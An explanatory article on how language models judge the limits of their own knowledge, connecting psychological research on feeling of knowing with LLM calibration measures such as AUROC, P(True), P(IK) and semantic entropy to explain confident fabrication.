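# How Language Models Monitor Their Own Knowledge, and Why They Fabricate Fluently

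## How a language model answers, and what monitoring one's own knowledge means

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They answer many factual questions correctly, but they also produce fluent, confident statements of fact without an adequate basis. These fabrications are commonly called "hallucinations". Whether a model fabricates depends on the knowledge it has stored and on whether any internal process detects the limits of that knowledge. Psychologists have studied people's ability to monitor their own knowledge since the 1960s, and language model researchers have adopted much of their vocabulary.

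Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, has both succeeded and failed at monitoring its own knowledge. Researchers made up the name Michael Batkin and asked the model which sport he plays. It apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name. When asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". That paper is real and famous, but Karpathy did not write it, and nothing in the model's wording gave a reader reason to check.

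### From predicted text to an answer

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The surrounding software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

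p(answer | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that this product is the only confidence signal built into a model. A model writes a phrase such as "I am 80% sure" only if a prompt or earlier training leads it to. The product measures how likely a particular wording is, not how likely the statement is to be true.

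The probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens depend on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Facts that recur in the text affect the weights, but they aren't stored as a list that anyone could look up or with a clear record of where they came from. Text in the prompt, such as a user's question, a pasted document or a page of search results, is available word for word while the model answers and doesn't change the weights. An answer can draw on both the weights and the prompt, and its wording may not show which of them supplied a fact.

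Between reading a token and predicting the next, the model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden activations, in a series of layers. Users never see these activations, but researchers can study them with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations, such as whether the answer the model is about to give will be right. If a probe succeeds on questions it was not trained on, the activations carry information about that property. A probe alone cannot show whether the model uses that information.

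A model trained only to predict text tends to guess plausibly rather than admit ignorance. When researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the formatting that marks a conversation, it continued with pickleball. This is a reasonable prediction, since sentences that begin that way nearly always name a sport. The apology in the conversational version comes from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on example requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the assistant is trained to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Either method can teach abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not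 know, but may also distort the confidence the model expresses.

### The object level and the meta level

Most work on self-monitoring in language models borrows its terms from *Metamemory* (1990), in which the psychologists Nelson and Narens divided thinking into two levels. The object level carries out a task, such as searching memory for the capital of Finland, and the meta level keeps a running model of how the task is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level. Control is the flow back, by which the meta level starts, continues or stops what the object level is doing. Nelson and Narens compared monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Speaking provides no information from the other end, so control needs monitoring to guide it. Monitoring can also occur without control, as in their example of a time traveller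 who can watch history but not change it.

In rough outline, a person asked a factual question in this scheme first has a quick feeling of knowing, a judgment made before any answer is available, which determines whether they search memory at all. If the search finds nothing and the feeling fades, they give up. If a candidate answer comes to mind, they give it only if their confidence in it passes a threshold. A wrong answer that passes is a "commission error", the closest thing in the scheme to a fabrication.

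A person's threshold for answering can change without any change in memory. Nelson and Narens cite experiments in which people who had taken marijuana gave more wrong answers than usual but recalled just as many right ones. At high altitude on Mount Everest, people gave fewer wrong answers, again with no change in correct recall. The number of errors a person makes is therefore a poor measure of how much they know. Similarly, a language model may fabricate less because it has learned more or merely because it answers less often.

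Nelson and Narens also proposed treating people's reports about their own memories as data to check against performance. This is how a specialist in optics approaches a telescope, studying where it is accurate and where it distorts, whereas an astronomer looks through it and trusts the image. The same approach suits a model's stated confidence. Researchers can measure how well it tracks correctness without first deciding whether the model has any inner awareness to report.

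AI evaluators have since adopted the division between monitoring and control. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for testing AI systems against human cognitive abilities, classes confidence, error detection and judgments about where information came from as monitoring, and error correction as control. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found that the wider field has no settled definition of metacognition, and that many papers apply the word to any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its output. A model can follow an instruction to do that for every answer without detecting which answers need revision.

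### Three ways a fabrication can arise

The simplest cause of fabrication is missing knowledge. The model's weights contained nothing about Michael Batkin, but the next word had to be a sport, and continuing the text involved no step where not knowing could have changed the answer. If the missing fact exists, more training data or a search tool can supply it.

The same model was just as ignorant about Batkin but declined to answer, so ignorance alone does not explain the Karpathy answer. The model seems to have failed at monitoring its knowledge, treating a familiar name as a sign that it knew the answer. People make a similar mistake. Someone asked for the capital of Australia may wrongly think of Sydney and have a strong feeling of knowing. That person may well have Canberra stored in memory too, so monitoring can fail even when the knowledge is present.

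A model can also fabricate when its monitoring works but doesn't affect its control. The clearest evidence of this in language models comes from Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*. Before attempting each problem, nine models rated from 0 to 1 how likely they were to solve it. Afterward, they rated how likely their answer was to be right. (The paper calls the later rating a "judgment of learning", but Nelson and Narens use that term for a prediction about future recall. A rating of an answer already given is a confidence judgment.) The models were right more often on problems they had rated higher, but they did not consistently reason for longer, or for less time, on the ones they had rated low.

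Cao and colleagues then used a small external classifier, fitted on 100 separate problems, to decide from the two ratings whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 should keep its answer or try again. Accuracy on 1,859 questions rose from 48.3% to 56.9%. Some of the gain must come from the extra attempts, since the model averaged 2.4 per question. But making four attempts at every question and combining them reached only 53.7%, at nearly twice the cost, so the ratings evidently helped direct the extra attempts. These results show that a model can produce a usable signal without acting on it. They cover only hard problems in science, programming and images, however, and leave open how often models state invented facts because such a signal goes unused.

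*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) came closer to testing the decision that matters for fabrication, which is whether to keep an answer or withdraw it. Twenty models answered 524 test items and, on most of them, then had to make this choice. Cacioli's main score is the share of wrong answers that a model withdraws minus the share of right answers that it withdraws. Eight models scored 15 percentage points or more, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 highest at 39. Five others, four of them versions of Google's Gemini, kept at least 95% of their answers, whether right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although on four of the five tasks concerned, every answer that Cacioli scored was right.

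Five models kept nearly all their answers, which Cacioli interprets as consistent with monitoring without control. A model with no monitoring at all would also behave this way. Choosing to keep or withdraw an answer is itself an act of control, and a choice that never varies gives no evidence of whether monitoring informs it. Telling the two cases apart requires a separate measure of monitoring on the same questions, such as a confidence rating or a probe. Each model was also tested only once, and 12 of the 20 changed their pattern from one task to another.

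### Calibration and sensitivity

Confidence ratings can be judged on calibration and sensitivity. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its average level. The usual measure of sensitivity is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

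Suppose three models each answer the same 100 questions and each gets 60 right. They differ only in the confidence they report.

| Confidence reported | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| 99% on the 60 right answers, 90% on the 40 wrong ones | 0.366 | 1 |
| 90% on 60 answers (54 of them right), 15% on the other 40 (6 right) | 0 | 0.875 |

The calibration error here is the "expected calibration error". To compute it, one groups the answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups. For the model that reports 99% or 90%, the gap is 0.01 on 60 answers and 0.90 on 40, which gives 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.366. (Putting all 100 answers into one wide group would give 0.354 instead. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that published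 values depend on such choices, which papers rarely justify.)

The model that reports 60% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help the user identify the 40 wrong answers. Every right answer ties with every wrong one, so its AUROC is 0.5. The model that reports 99% or 90% is very overconfident about its mistakes, yet every right answer ranks above every wrong one. A user who knew this pattern could discard all answers below 95% and be left with the 60 correct ones. The last model in the table is closer to what a user would want in practice. Pairing each of its 60 right answers with each of its 40 wrong ones gives 2,400 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,836 pairs, the two tie in 528, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 36. Counting each tie as half gives 2,100 out of 2,400, an AUROC of 0.875.

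Specialists disagree about which property matters more. Nelson and Narens concentrated on sensitivity and quoted with approval the view that it is more fundamental. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful once a model is in service, because it depends only on the ranking of the confidence numbers and not on what they mean. The answer depends largely on who uses the number. An engineer with a thousand past answers can find a sensible cut-off for a badly calibrated model, but no adjustment will help if the model's confidence never varies. A person who asks a single question and reads "90% sure" has no other answers to compare it with, and needs answers given with that confidence to be right about 90% of the time. Developers currently publish little that would help that person. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5,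 Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures.

AUROC is also a flawed way to compare monitoring across models or tasks, because it tends to rise with skill at the task itself. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the extreme case of a person who guesses at chance between two options. Half the guesses are right, but only by luck, so the person has no way to tell the right ones from the wrong ones. Psychologists therefore measure skill separately, using d′ ("d-prime"). In a task such as sorting sentences into positive and negative, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of positive sentences that the subject calls positive, F is the share of negative sentences that the subject calls positive, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. With H at 84% and F at 16%, d′ is about 2. Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A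 signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, added meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. If meta-d′ is 1.4 in this example, then meta-d′ divided by d′ is 0.7, meaning that the subject's confidence captured 70% of the evidence available for it.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied the ratio to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium on three two-choice tasks and obtained values from about 0.65 to 0.90. AUROC largely followed d′. In one comparison, DeepSeek's model judging sentiment had a higher AUROC but a lower ratio than Mistral's judging whether a sentence came from speech or writing, so part of DeepSeek's apparent advantage in monitoring came from being better at its task.

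The ratio, however, only works for questions that offer a choice between two options, which excludes open questions such as "Who wrote this paper?" Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that applying the formula to open questions computes d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of right and wrong answers, so the ratio comes out near 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli published such ratios in an earlier version of the paper and has since withdrawn them, but the review by Liu and colleagues still relies on them. The replacement measures how much knowing the model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right, as a fraction of the initial uncertainty. It works for open questions, where most fabrications occur, but it does not remove the influence of task skill, which the ratio was designed to do.

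## Feeling of knowing in people: reading memory or inferring from cues

AUROC and similar measures show how well people's judgments track what they know, but not how people arrive at those judgments. Someone who cannot recall a name may still feel sure of knowing it, and these feelings of knowing are right more often than chance. Either the mind can detect a memory it cannot recall, or the person is inferring from other clues.

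### Hart's procedure

*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) introduced the procedure that most later researchers have used. People first try to recall the answers to general knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. For each question they miss, they predict whether they would recognise the answer if they saw it. They then take a multiple-choice test on those questions. Recognition is usually easier than recall, so the test can reveal knowledge that recall missed. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, Hart found that the predictions were fairly accurate. Many later studies replicated the result, according to Koriat (1995).

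People's feeling-of-knowing judgments are only fairly accurate. In *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984), 32 students ranked questions they had missed by how likely they thought they were to recognise the answers. The rankings predicted recognition with an average gamma of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ignoring ties, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65.

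Some of the error comes from the multiple-choice test, since people can guess or rule out wrong options. Nelson and colleagues tried a test without options. They flashed the correct answer on a screen for about 27 milliseconds, then for slightly longer each time, until the student could read it. Students needed fewer flashes for answers they had felt they knew. The relationship was weak (a gamma of 0.16 in the expected direction), but it suggests that the feeling reflects more than skill at multiple choice.

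### Direct access to memory

Hart's explanation was that people have an internal monitor that detects whether an item is in memory, even when they cannot retrieve it. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know*, compares this monitor to the directory of a computer disk, which lists file names so that a user can check whether a file exists without opening it. Such a monitor would help a person with an unreliable memory stop searching for items that were never stored and avoid relearning items already in memory.

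Direct access easily explains why the feeling of knowing is often right, but it has more trouble explaining the errors. If people could consult a directory of their memory, they should detect the correct answer even while giving a wrong one. Koriat argues that researchers unknowingly built this assumption into their experiments. Suppose an experimenter asks which tiny principality lies between France and Spain. The experimenter moves on from a person who answers "Andorra", but asks a person who answers "Liechtenstein" how likely they are to recognise the correct answer. That question reveals that Liechtenstein is wrong. Yet both people have found an answer, and neither may have any independent way to tell whether it is right.

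In a weaker version of direct access, which needs no directory, people retrieve fragments of the correct answer and base the feeling of knowing on those. They must still distinguish correct fragments from incorrect ones, and how they do this is much of what a theory of the feeling of knowing needs to explain.

### Familiar questions

Inferential accounts hold that when people can't recall an item, they estimate whether they know it from cues that usually accompany knowledge, such as how familiar the question seems. On these accounts, people never detect the missing item itself.

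Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing*, used arithmetic to test whether the feeling of knowing comes from reading memory. People practised problems and had to decide quickly, for each one they saw, whether to retrieve the answer from memory or work it out. Some new problems reused practised numbers with a different operation, such as 23 × 47 after 23 + 47. The familiar numbers raised the feeling of knowing, although people had never learned the answers to these problems. Reder and Ritter concluded that an early feeling of knowing is not simply an early reading of the answer.

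*Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments* (Schwartz and Metcalfe, 1992) separated the familiarity of the question from memory for the answer. People studied pairs of words and later tried to recall the second word (the target) when they saw the first (the cue). Targets they had produced themselves were easier to recall than targets they had only read, but the feeling of knowing was the same for both. People had also rated half of the cues for pleasantness beforehand, which made those cues more familiar and raised the feeling of knowing but did not improve recall. Direct access predicts the opposite pattern, because a feeling based on the memory itself should get stronger when the memory does.

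Schwartz and Metcalfe found an exception in a third experiment, which used general knowledge questions. After people first tried to recall the answer, the researchers exposed them to either the cue or the target, and both kinds of exposure raised the feeling of knowing. Familiarity with the question is clearly a powerful influence on that feeling, but it may not be the only one.

### Whatever comes to mind

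Koriat's accessibility account holds that people judge whether they know an answer from how much comes to mind when they search for it, and how easily. Even a failed search usually turns up something, such as a first letter, a related name or a vague impression of the meaning. People cannot directly check whether this material is correct. Nelson and Narens defended a similar position, which they called the "no-magic hypothesis".

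Koriat tested the account with a task that counted wrong fragments as well as right ones. Thirty students saw a string of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second. After 18 seconds of a distracting task, they reported as many of the letters as they could. They lost all their points for a string if they reported even one wrong letter, which discouraged guessing. They then rated, from 0 to 100, their chances of picking out the string from eight options, and took that test.

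| Letters reported, right or wrong | Average feeling of knowing | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6% |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2% |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2% |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7% |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0% |

Students' feeling of knowing rose with the number of letters they reported. Recognition also rose, but less regularly. Among strings with the same number of right letters, those with more wrong letters received higher ratings in 19 of 20 comparisons but had lower recognition in 15 of 19. The students' ratings were useful overall because 89% of the letters they reported were right. In this account, the feeling is accurate only because people who are free to stay silent recall far more correct material than incorrect.

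Students had some sense of their errors. When they reported four letters, their average rating was 88.6 if all four were right and 82.0 if some were wrong. Koriat argues that correct material comes to mind faster and that people treat speed as another cue. A second experiment, with five-letter strings, supported this. For the same number of letters reported, ratings averaged 43 when students started answering quickly and 39 when they did not.

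Another of Koriat's experiments shows that a wrong impression can raise the feeling of knowing. Twenty-four Hebrew-speaking students learned the meanings of 48 made-up words, half of them pleasant and half unpleasant. When students couldn't recall a meaning, they sometimes had a hunch about whether it was pleasant or unpleasant. The hunch could be wrong. For example, a student might think that a word meaning "grief" meant something pleasant. Students rated their chances of recognising the meaning on a scale from 17 to 100, and the average was 47.3 after a wrong hunch, 50.1 after a correct one and 34.9 after none. The ratings after wrong and correct hunches were not reliably different. The extra confidence after a wrong hunch did not reflect better memory, because students then recognised 53.7% of the meanings, compared with 59.6% when they had no hunch.

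The students' hunches were spontaneous, so the words that prompted them may have differed in other ways from the words that did not. The ratings in this experiment also did not reliably predict recognition, even when the hunches were right. The experiment provides good evidence about what raises the feeling of knowing, but little about why the feeling is usually accurate.

### Can an observer do as well?

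If people have privileged access to their own memories, their judgments should contain information that no outsider could get from their answers. Nelson and Narens had observers watch people attempt recall and make their judgments, noting their facial expressions and the time they spent on each question. The observers predicted recognition better than chance, but less accurately than the people themselves.

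Koriat argued that the private information in such cases is just the material that comes to mind. Once an experimenter can see that material, the person's advantage should disappear, and with the letter strings it did. The experimenter could predict recognition with 72% accuracy by assuming that students would recognise any string for which they had reported at least three letters. Predictions from the students' own ratings, counting those above each student's median as a "yes", were 61% accurate.

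That comparison is harsh on the students because splitting ratings at the median forces about half of the predictions to be "no", even for a student who recognised nearly every string. Koriat's comparison across the full range of scores is fairer. In the experiment with four letters, the ratings and the number of letters predicted recognition about equally well, with average correlations of 0.34 and 0.33. With five letters, the count did better (0.31, against 0.21 for the ratings). The students' feelings therefore predicted recognition no better than an outsider could by counting letters. However, random consonants offer few other clues, whereas people judging real-world knowledge can also consider whether what comes to mind is plausible.

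### When monitoring fails separately from memory

Studies of people with brain damage also separate memory from the monitoring of memory, showing that poor memory alone does not destroy the feeling of knowing. Shimamura and Squire (1986) compared patients with Korsakoff syndrome with patients whose amnesia had other causes. Korsakoff syndrome is a severe memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking, and some patients also confabulate, stating false memories in good faith. The Korsakoff patients were poor at predicting which answers they would recognise, while the other amnesic patients predicted about as well as healthy people.

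The frontal lobes are a plausible source of the difference. Schacter (1987), in *Memory, amnesia, and frontal lobe dysfunction*, reviewed evidence that amnesic patients with signs of frontal damage have particular trouble judging when and where they learned something. In one experiment, Squire gave people two lists of sentences and later asked which list each sentence came from. Healthy people took the test after a longer delay, so that they recognised the sentences no better than the Korsakoff patients. The Korsakoff patients were still worse at identifying the list. Other amnesic patients identified the list as well as healthy people who recognised the sentences equally well. Among the Korsakoff patients, those who scored lower on tests sensitive to frontal damage were also worse at identifying the list, but no worse at recognising the sentences.

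Huppert and Piercy's experiment, which Schacter also describes, suggests what such patients may rely on. People saw pictures on two days and then judged whether they had seen each one "today" or "yesterday".

| Pictures seen | Korsakoff patients answering "today" | Healthy people answering "today" |
|---|---|---|
| Once, that day | 36% | 68% |
| Three times, the day before | 36% | 9% |

The patients may have judged by the overall strength of the memory, which recent and repeated viewings would both increase. Schacter notes that generally weak memory could also produce this pattern, but in a later experiment healthy people still judged the timing better after a long delay. These tasks measure memory for time rather than the feeling of knowing, so they support the frontal explanation only indirectly.

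Defenders of direct access could point to Shimamura and Squire's result as evidence of a separate monitor that brain damage can disable. The result also fits an inferential account, since a person can have cues but weigh them badly. Nor need it contradict Koriat's account, in which the accuracy of monitoring depends closely on the share of retrieved material that is correct, not on how much a person can remember. An amnesic patient who recalls little but is rarely wrong about it could still have a trustworthy feeling of knowing.

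### Consistency rather than correctness

Confidence in an answer already given raises a similar problem, since people cannot compare their answers with the truth. *Subjective Confidence in Perceptual Judgments* (Koriat, 2011) tested a "self-consistency model" of how people form this confidence. In the model, a person choosing between two options draws on a number of considerations and picks the option that most of them favour. The more strongly the considerations agree, the more confident the person is, so a split of six to one produces more confidence than a split of four to three. This agreement does not show whether the considerations are sound.

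Confident people tend to be right when most people's considerations point towards the truth, and wrong when a question misleads nearly everyone in the same way. Koriat found this pattern in 1976, when people guessed how pairs of English opposites matched their translations in unrelated languages. Their feeling of knowing was stronger for correct matches on items that most people got right, and for incorrect matches on items that most people got wrong.

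Earlier work had confirmed the model's predictions for general knowledge and social attitudes, and Koriat's 2011 experiments extended them to perception. The attitude results are especially informative because a question about someone's opinion has no correct answer, so confidence in the answer must reflect something other than correctness.

Caziot and Mamassian (2021), in *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency*, reached a similar conclusion from experiments in which people's perception was biased. Confidence followed the biased reports and response times, whatever the source of the bias. This suggests that confidence tracks the consistency of people's perceptions, whereas the standard view is that it estimates the probability of being correct. For example, if a bias makes a slightly longer line look equal to a shorter one, people should be least sure when the lines look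 equal to them, rather than when the lines really are equal. People could judge how reliable their perceptions were, but did not notice how biased they were. Outside such experiments, consistent perceptions are usually accurate too, so consistency is usually a reasonable guide.

### What the accounts predict

The four accounts make different predictions about any system that judges its own knowledge.

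| Account | What should raise the judgment | When the judgment should mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Adding the fact to memory | Seldom, even when a wrong answer comes to mind |
| Familiarity | Earlier exposure to terms in the question | When the topic is familiar but the fact is missing |
| Accessibility | More material coming to mind, or the same material coming faster | When much of that material is wrong |
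| Self-consistency | More agreement among the considerations behind an answer | When those considerations share the same error |

Timing offers another test. If people rely on what their search turns up, they should judge better after searching longer, because early associations can be plentiful and irrelevant. There is no obvious reason for a delay to help if people read their memory directly. Several accounts can also be true of the same person at different moments. Koriat suggests that a familiar question may prompt the search, and that the material it produces may then become the basis for the feeling.

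Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, drew on Koriat's account to train models to judge what they know. They caution that their method does not validate the account as a theory of human judgment. Good average accuracy would not show which account applies to a given system either, because familiar topics, plentiful associations and consistent answers all tend to accompany knowledge on ordinary questions. The accounts predict different judgments only on questions where one of these cues is present but the knowledge is missing.

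## What a model's confidence measures

People's confidence follows cues such as how easily material comes to mind and how well the considerations they think of agree with one another. The cues that a language model's confidence follows depend partly on how researchers measure it. They can read the probability the model assigns to the answer's words, ask the model for a number, ask it whether a given answer is true, compare several of its answers to the same question, or train a probe on its activations. The same answer can receive high confidence by one method and low by another.

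### The probability of the words

The method that needs the least computation uses the probability the model assigned to its answer. This is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so longer answers score lower even when they are just as likely to be true. Researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities to remove this effect. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) do this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, but acknowledge that it has little theoretical justification.

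Averaging also doesn't account for different wordings of the same answer. A model may divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", so each one seems doubtful.

Multiple-choice questions avoid this because the model only has to produce the letter of an option. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters this way. The largest models were well calibrated across a wide range of subjects. (These models had not been trained with RLHF, which distorted the probabilities in a brief side test.) Calibration and accuracy both fell sharply when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which the 52-billion-parameter model chose too rarely. It could compare the listed options, but was much worse at recognising that none of them was right. A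 model has to make a similar judgement when it lacks the answer to an open question.

### Asking the model

Researchers can ask a model how confident it is. One prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale. They can do this even when a developer hides the token probabilities. But the reply is generated text, and it may depend more on the wording of the prompt than on what the model knows. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

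A model may compute information relevant to its confidence even when the number it states hardly varies. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) traced the stated number to its origin by altering, swapping and blocking activations. Information about confidence passed from the tokens of the answer to the first position after it, and from there to the place where the model states the number. This stored information explained variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not, so the number reflects more than how likely the words were. It may still be a poor guide to correctness. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a finding by Miao and Ungar (2026) that activations represent calibration and stated confidence along directions at right angles. A model could therefore carry information about its accuracy that the stated number does not reflect.

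Kadavath and colleagues asked models to judge their own answers. The model answered a question, then saw the question again with its answer and the options "True" and "False". P(True) is the probability it gave to "True". Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples from the same task, it became reasonably calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall.

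Models judged one of their own answers better when they first saw five of their answers to the same question, although this helped less with computer code and mathematical word problems than with short answers. Models of every size were also better at judging answers from smaller models than their own, because a model's own wrong answers are ones it has just treated as probable. P(True) can be used on a new task without retraining, but it needed examples from that task to be well calibrated.

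### Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues had a model produce ten answers to each question, choosing tokens partly at random. A second language model then compared the answers, and the researchers put two answers in the same group if each implied the other in the context of the question. Finally, they computed the entropy of the groups:

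semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of meaning c, and the sum runs over all the meanings found. The standard version estimates p(c) from token probabilities. A simpler version uses the share of answers with meaning c, so it doesn't need access to the model's probabilities, and it works about as well. For example, suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia ten times.

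| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Canberra every time, in ten different wordings | 0 |
| Canberra six times, Sydney three times, Melbourne once | 0.90 |
| Ten different cities | 2.30 |
| Sydney every time | 0 |

The calculation for the second row is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90. An entropy based on exact wording would give the first row the maximum of 2.30, as if all ten answers disagreed. The method's main weakness, shown in the last row, is that a wrong answer repeated ten times gets the same score as a right one.

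Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks, including trivia, biology and simple mathematics. It predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy based on wording. The models, versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, are now old. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap between it and semantic entropy may be smaller today.

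Long passages need extra steps, because two biographies can differ in what they mention without disagreeing. The researchers split each of 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered those questions afresh, and the researchers treated a claim as doubtful if its answers varied. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

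The grouping can go wrong. In one case it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service launched, which made a correct answer look uncertain. The researchers also say the method applies only to arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. They call these errors "confabulations", a term from neurology. The method does not apply to mistakes that a model has learned from its training data and repeats consistently.

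### Predicting success before answering

A feeling of knowing comes before the answer, but P(True) and semantic entropy can be computed only after the model has produced at least one answer. Kadavath and colleagues therefore trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, added a small output layer to the model, and retrained the whole model to predict the share of answers that were right. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know".

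To test how well P(IK) generalized to new tasks, they trained one version on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming. Neither version was trained on math word problems. The table gives AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower Brier scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

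| Test task | Trained on trivia only: AUROC / Brier | Trained on four tasks: AUROC / Brier |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Programming | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

The model's ranking of questions transferred to new tasks better than its calibration did. After training on trivia alone, the model separated the arithmetic problems it could solve from those it could not, but its probabilities were far from the actual success rates. On story completion, it gave almost every question a low P(IK), and its Brier score was much worse than if it had always predicted 50%. P(IK) still changed appropriately in some situations that were absent from training. For example, it rose when the prompt included a relevant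 document.

A prediction of this kind could reflect only how hard a question is for models in general. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that were trained on different text. Each was slightly better at predicting its own success than the other's, which suggests that P(IK) includes some information about the particular model.

A variant that needs less compute leaves the model unchanged and fits a classifier to its activations. Farquhar and colleagues used one as a comparison and got an average AUROC of 0.687. It did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions.

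### What models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy

Poor transfer raises the question of what such training teaches. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, examined this in ten open-weight models. They used five sets of multiple-choice questions: academic subjects with four or ten options, medicine with four, and arithmetic with four or ten. They held out whole topics for testing. In medicine, for example, they trained the models on questions from 18 categories and tested them on ophthalmology, physiology and skin.

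The models chose an option directly, with no working, so the researchers could read the probability of each option from a single prediction. They defined accuracy as the probability on the correct option. They defined output consistency as

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option it favours, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is one of the wrong ones.

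The researchers first asked each model to state its chance of answering correctly. These estimates had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy on the test questions, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers then added small trainable components and a final-layer linear probe to each model, and trained both to predict the original model's accuracy from the question and options. The correlation rose to 0.73, and it improved for every model and dataset.

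The whole increase cannot be attributed to training, because the first figure comes from a written percentage and the second from a probe. The untrained models also received plain text instead of the conversational format used in instruction tuning, which may have lowered the first figure. A probe fitted to those models would have shown how much information they already contained.

The main result is that the trained confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. In Qwen3.5-9B, a model from Alibaba, confidence on the held-out medical topics had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. When the model reliably chose the same wrong option, its accuracy was close to zero, but its predicted accuracy was often high, as it was for answers the model knew. The prediction never fell below 25%, the level of chance, although the model did worse than chance on many questions.

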